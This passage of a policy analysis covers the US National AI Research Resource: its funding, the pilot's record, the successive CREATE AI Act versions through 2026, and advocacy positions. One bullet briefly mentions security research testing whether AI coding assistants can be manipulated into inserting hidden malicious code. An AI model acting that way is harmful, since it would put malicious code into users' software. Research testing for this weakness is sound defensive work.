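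The center is a coordinating office, and its $35 million won't buy many supercomputers. The computing has to come from agencies, universities and companies. The hubs add $100 million, bringing the two programs to $135 million in total, while the Task Force's plan would have cost $440 million every year.

This comparison leaves out some federal spending that helps NAIRR. NSF's general supercomputing budget pays for machines, such as DeltaAI at the University of Illinois, that NAIRR users share with other scientists. NSF is also building a Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas center, and envisions it as a key part of a future NAIRR. NSF's main NAIRR page lists what each partner contributes but gives no annual budget for the program, so it's hard to tell how much public money supports it.

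NSF as a whole is in a weaker position than these announcements suggest. In April 2025 it began terminating large numbers of grants after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reported that some of these grants covered AI topics, including deepfake detection. The White House's 2027 budget would also cut non-defense R&D by 10%.

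In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan wrote that the plan tells NSF to expand NAIRR, lead new research labs and build testbeds while the administration is "gutting" the agency. This seems like a serious problem for NAIRR in particular, because an allocation provides computer time but doesn't pay the graduate student who would use it. If NSF expands NAIRR while cutting research grants, some universities could end up with more computing and fewer people to do the research.

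### Does sharing existing machines help?

One criticism of the pilot, which is largely true, is that it mostly redistributes existing computing. Summit was an old machine, NSF's supercomputers already served scientists, and much of the companies' contribution was time on their existing clouds. Some researchers could also have gone elsewhere, since DOE already had several programs for outside users and its facilities served nearly 40,000 people in fiscal 2023, according to Das.

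But BPC's 2020 claim was mainly about access, and redistribution can improve access. A professor at a small university may not know which of a dozen federal programs to apply to, or may need a cloud service instead of a supercomputer. A single portal and a help desk can help that professor even if the country has no more chips than before.

Several of the projects fit this description:

- Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. They found a new security risk.
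- The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture is training a model to identify crop pests, using a dataset of more than 134 million images with text descriptions.
- A University of Illinois team is working with Gallaudet University to make science videos accessible to deaf and hard-of-hearing students, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.
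- Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric will let researchers study how large language models process information internally.

Companies may neglect these kinds of public-interest research. But NSF chose the examples, so they are probably better than the typical project. NSF also writes that many teams would have found the work difficult or impossible without an allocation, but it doesn't compare them with similar teams that didn't get one.

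Reaching a given level of AI performance gets much cheaper every year, so a researcher with a modest allocation can do more to adapt or test an existing model with the same credits. This doesn't help universities catch up with the newest models, because companies benefit from the same savings and spend far more. A professor can probably do much more in 2026 than in 2020, but is probably also further behind the frontier.

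The record therefore supports a modest version of BPC's argument about access, because hundreds of research teams wanted shared computing and have used it to do real work. It offers much less evidence on BPC's concern that universities were losing their role in basic research. NSF's count of supported teams doesn't show whether professors stayed in academia or whether their students got a better education.

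The evidence is weakest on competitiveness. At the 2025 House hearing, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University testified that "We simply cannot compete against China" without NAIRR. The pilot had made a little over 150 awards by then, and it's hard to believe that America's position in AI depended on them. Her claim is more plausible as a prediction about the next generation of researchers, but two and a half years of a small pilot provide little evidence about that.

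## The CREATE AI Act from 2023 to 2026

No law requires NSF to keep running the pilot. The CREATE AI Act ("Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence") would give NAIRR a permanent legal basis. It is an authorization bill, so it would create the program without funding it. Congressional committees have approved versions of it three times, but neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on any of them as of early December 2026.

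### The first attempt

Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the CREATE AI Act as S. 2714 on July 27, 2023, with Democrat Cory Booker and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the 2020 bill to create the Task Force, led the House version, H.R. 5077. The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 2714 in July 2024. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 5077 on September 11, along with eight other AI bills (Axios, 2024).

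Neither bill passed before the Congress ended. In Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), published that November, the institute's executive director, Russell Wald, said the bill would have to be attached to legislation that Congress had to pass anyway. He called the bill "low-hanging fruit," and 78 academic, industry and civic leaders had just signed an open letter urging its passage. The Senate committee formally reported its rewritten bill on December 17, according to the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024), and the Congress ended a little over two weeks later. Unfinished bills expire at the end of a Congress, so supporters had to start again without Eshoo, who had retired.

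### What the 2025 bill would set up

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on March 26, 2025. The bill would give NSF one year to establish NAIRR. Its management structure for NAIRR mostly follows the Task Force's design.

The director of the White House science office would chair a steering subcommittee and choose its members from federal agencies with a stake in AI research. The subcommittee would approve NAIRR's operating plan, review its budget, set performance measures and publish an annual report. An NSF program office with at least three full-time employees (the Task Force wanted eight to ten) would select the Operating Entity through a competition. The Operating Entity would maintain the portal, train users and draft NAIRR's policies. The program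 office would review the entity's work every year and replace it if the work was unsatisfactory.

The users would be US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies, federally funded research centers and small businesses that have received federal money. NSF and the White House science office could add other categories of user, and a startup with no federal funding could get access only that way. People working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could not use NAIRR.

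NAIRR would have to offer computing, data, training and testbeds, which are facilities for measuring and testing AI systems. The computing would include commercial cloud services and access to AI models. But all of this is "subject to the availability of appropriations," so very little is guaranteed unless Congress funds it.

The bill would also allocate a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security or trustworthiness, and give those projects priority whenever demand exceeded supply. It doesn't define a significant percentage. Still, this requirement is a stronger commitment to research that companies may neglect than the pilot's early focus on safe and trustworthy AI, which was only NSF's choice.

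H.R. 2385 authorizes no specific sum, while the Task Force's draft bill would have authorized $440 million a year. A new one-sentence section in H.R. 2385 would let NAIRR accept cash, services and personal property from the private sector. The sponsors said that NAIRR could then have its effect "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure," as quoted in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) by the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers. The section contains no rules on conflicts of interest, although the likely donors sell the AI systems that some NAIRR users would be testing.

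The sponsors also changed the bill's stated purposes. The 2023 Senate bill, as introduced, aimed to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and to improve access for groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering. H.R. 2385 drops both phrases and aims instead to "propel the strategic development" of AI capabilities. The new wording probably helped the bill's prospects with a Republican Congress and White House. It had little effect on the working provisions, since the bill still gives priority to safety research.

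### Two slimmer versions in 2026

The same four senators introduced S. 4441, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), on April 29, 2026. It is much shorter than H.R. 2385. Under the bill, NAIRR would "connect" researchers and educators to resources provided by federal agencies, state governments and outside organizations. An office inside NSF's existing cyberinfrastructure division would run NAIRR.

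In June, the House Science Committee replaced the text of H.R. 2385. The version posted for its meeting, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), uses much of the Senate's language but gives NSF more discretion.

| | H.R. 2385, March 2025 | S. 4441, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must establish NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | If its director finds the pilot successful, with no deadline |
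| Oversight by other agencies | New subcommittee chaired by the White House science office | None | Coordination with an existing interagency AI committee |
| Dedicated NSF office | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Outside operator | Required | One or more, as needed | Optional |
| Priority for safety and ethics research | Yes | No | No |
| Independent evaluation | Yes | No | No |
| Outside contributions | Private cash, services and property | Resources from agencies, states and outside organizations | Resources from the same sources, and NSF must seek partners for in-kind contributions |
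| Sum authorized | None | None | None |

The 2026 versions drop most of the Task Force's design. Losing the steering subcommittee may do little harm, because NSF has run the pilot without a statutory one. Removing the independent evaluation is worse, because the main public accounts of NAIRR's performance would then come from NSF or the organization running NAIRR.

Public descriptions of the 2026 bills don't make these cuts clear. A release from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, lists four goals for S. 4441, including trustworthy AI, access for underrepresented groups, and the testing of AI systems. The bill has two goals, research and workforce skills, and neither includes any of those three items. The release seems to describe the 2023 bill. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal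 AI resource* likewise reported that the bill would create an "AI data commons," which is in H.R. 2385 but not in S. 4441. The House Science Committee summarized its substitute as "conforming and technical changes," even though it replaced the whole bill.

The condition about the pilot is probably a formality for now, because NSF has praised the pilot's results and is already setting up the permanent operations center. But the substitute doesn't define success, so a future director who disliked the program could decline to make the finding.

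Under another clause, which could cause trouble sooner, a qualifying institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern," a legal category that includes China. Read literally, this might exclude American universities with campuses in China, including New York University, whose professor Julia Stoyanovich testified for NAIRR in 2025. H.R. 2385 as introduced had a narrower rule that applied to individuals working for a listed government.

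### Where the bill stands

The House Science Committee approved the amended H.R. 2385 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Members adopted the substitute by voice vote, along with an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources interoperable. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill had been "ready for the finish line last congress."

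As of September 2, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and nine Republicans, and no action after the committee vote. The Senate bill had not advanced by mid-June, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). That need not hurt a bill whose House sponsors are mostly Democrats, but a lapse would mean a third round of introductions and committee votes.

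NAIRR is also part of at least one broader bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4 and asked for comments before introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would put NAIRR into law, set rules for the most advanced models, and preempt many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

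CRA thinks the CREATE AI Act will have to join a larger package to advance, much as Wald did in 2024. Joining this particular package could help the bill or delay it. NAIRR had no opponents in the committee vote, but overriding state AI laws is one of the most contested ideas in AI policy. If the two are tied together, a popular research program could wait years for agreement on a separate issue. On its own, the bill has to compete for attention with more than 300 other AI bills in this Congress, according to a Fortune (2026) op-ed by staff of the technology company Cognizant, who expected most of those bills to fail.

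### What BPC has said

BPC came closest to addressing the bill in May 2024, when it responded to the Senate's AI Roadmap. The Roadmap called for Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act and fund NAIRR. Three of the four senators who wrote it, Heinrich, Young and Rounds, were sponsors of the bill, S. 2714. BPC's statement praised all four senators by name and commended their Roadmap but did not mention the bill.

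BPC emphasized other parts of the Roadmap. It wanted the whole government to get its data ready for AI, and said the importance of funding NIST's work "cannot be overstated." It asked Congress to keep AI money separate from the general federal IT budget, so that AI projects would not displace cybersecurity upgrades. It also called DOE "central" to a national AI strategy, citing the department's supercomputers and its new FASST initiative, which was to apply DOE's AI expertise to energy, science and national security.

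This statement is not an endorsement of the CREATE AI Act. The Roadmap covered topics from health care to taxes, and an organization can welcome such a document without supporting every bill in it. BPC said it was heartened by the funding language, but in a passage about NIST.

The 2026 House substitute is a little closer to BPC's stated priorities than the earlier versions. It directs the energy secretary to support NAIRR's development, management and resources "as practicable and appropriate," and gives NIST a similar job. This is much weaker than the central role BPC described for DOE, and NSF would still be in charge. A different bill, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, more closely matches BPC's request for AI-ready data. That bill, which the committee also approved 29 to 0 on June 25, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal datasets to train AI models.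 These similarities don't show that BPC influenced or endorsed either bill's text.

BPC Action called for the House's bipartisan AI task force to continue on December 17, 2024, the same day the Senate committee reported S. 2714. That task force was a group of House members, separate from the NAIRR Task Force. Its report had 89 recommendations, including support for university research and for the infrastructure and data that AI research needs, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*. BPC Action's call was about how Congress should study AI, so it doesn't amount to a position on NAIRR.

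BPC is also missing from the sponsors' published lists of supporters. Heinrich's office named the AI Policy Network, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), Cognizant, SeedAI, the Business Software Alliance and Indiana University. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists ITI, SeedAI and the engineers' association IEEE-USA. These lists are evidently incomplete, since the advocacy group ARI says it endorsed the bill too (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). BPC's absence is thus little evidence of whether it supported the bill, opposed it or focused on other subjects.

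### Would a law help without money?

Supporters mostly argue that NAIRR needs to be permanent. Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) reports that the pilot began under an executive order that the next president revoked, and that Obernolte and Beyer's bill would keep NAIRR going regardless. A researcher planning a four-year project, or a company deciding whether to donate computing time, has good reason to care whether the program will last. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026), ITI's president, Jason Oxman, said he wanted NAIRR to be the hub where public and private partners share computing and data.

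The other arguments are about what happens if universities fall behind. Obernolte told the committee that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies." Booker said the costs had pushed too many researchers to the sidelines. Young said the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China." The bill wouldn't buy any computing, and NAIRR's ability to address the concerns about universities and China depends on how much computing it provides.

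CRA objected to this in 2025, even though its members would be among the main beneficiaries. If the law required NSF to run NAIRR and Congress didn't appropriate money for it, NSF would have to take the money from the rest of its budget. CRA thought private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It asked whether maintaining the program without federal support was "prudent" at a time of expected cuts to NSF's budget and staff.

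In July 2026, the White House's most senior science official said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In a shrinking budget, money for NAIRR could still easily come out of the grants that pay its users.

The law wouldn't create the problem CRA warned about, because NSF already pays for NAIRR out of its existing budget, but it would make it harder for NSF to scale the program back if money gets tight. The 2026 versions would require NSF to connect researchers with resources that others contribute, which is roughly what its operations center will do for $7 million a year. Because that duty is small, CRA's warning is much weaker when applied to these versions, but the program is also much smaller than the one the Task Force designed.

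Congress often funds programs before authorizing them, although supporters can also argue that the formal order is authorization first, then money. Heinrich's office says he put $30 million for NAIRR into the fiscal 2025 spending bill that covers NSF, before any law had established the program. That was about 7% of what the Task Force wanted per year, and including it in a bill didn't guarantee that Congress would provide it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI systems, is a clearer example. It also lacks a permanent basis in law, yet Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026.

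The House Science Committee was willing to specify funding in other bills. On the day it approved the CREATE AI Act, it approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year for that center. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee also approved an AI education bill for NSF that authorizes about $1.06 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Congress often appropriates less than it authorizes, but supporters of a program can use an authorized sum to press appropriators for the full amount. NAIRR's supporters would not have such a figure.

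The CREATE AI Act would still be useful for a coordinating service. It would protect the portal, the help desk and the agreements with partners from a president who wanted to end them by order. It would also give other agencies explicit authority to contribute, and let NSF charge some users for extra computing and keep the fees. Universities that need more computing than the current partners are willing to give would depend on the annual spending bills, whether or not the Act passes.
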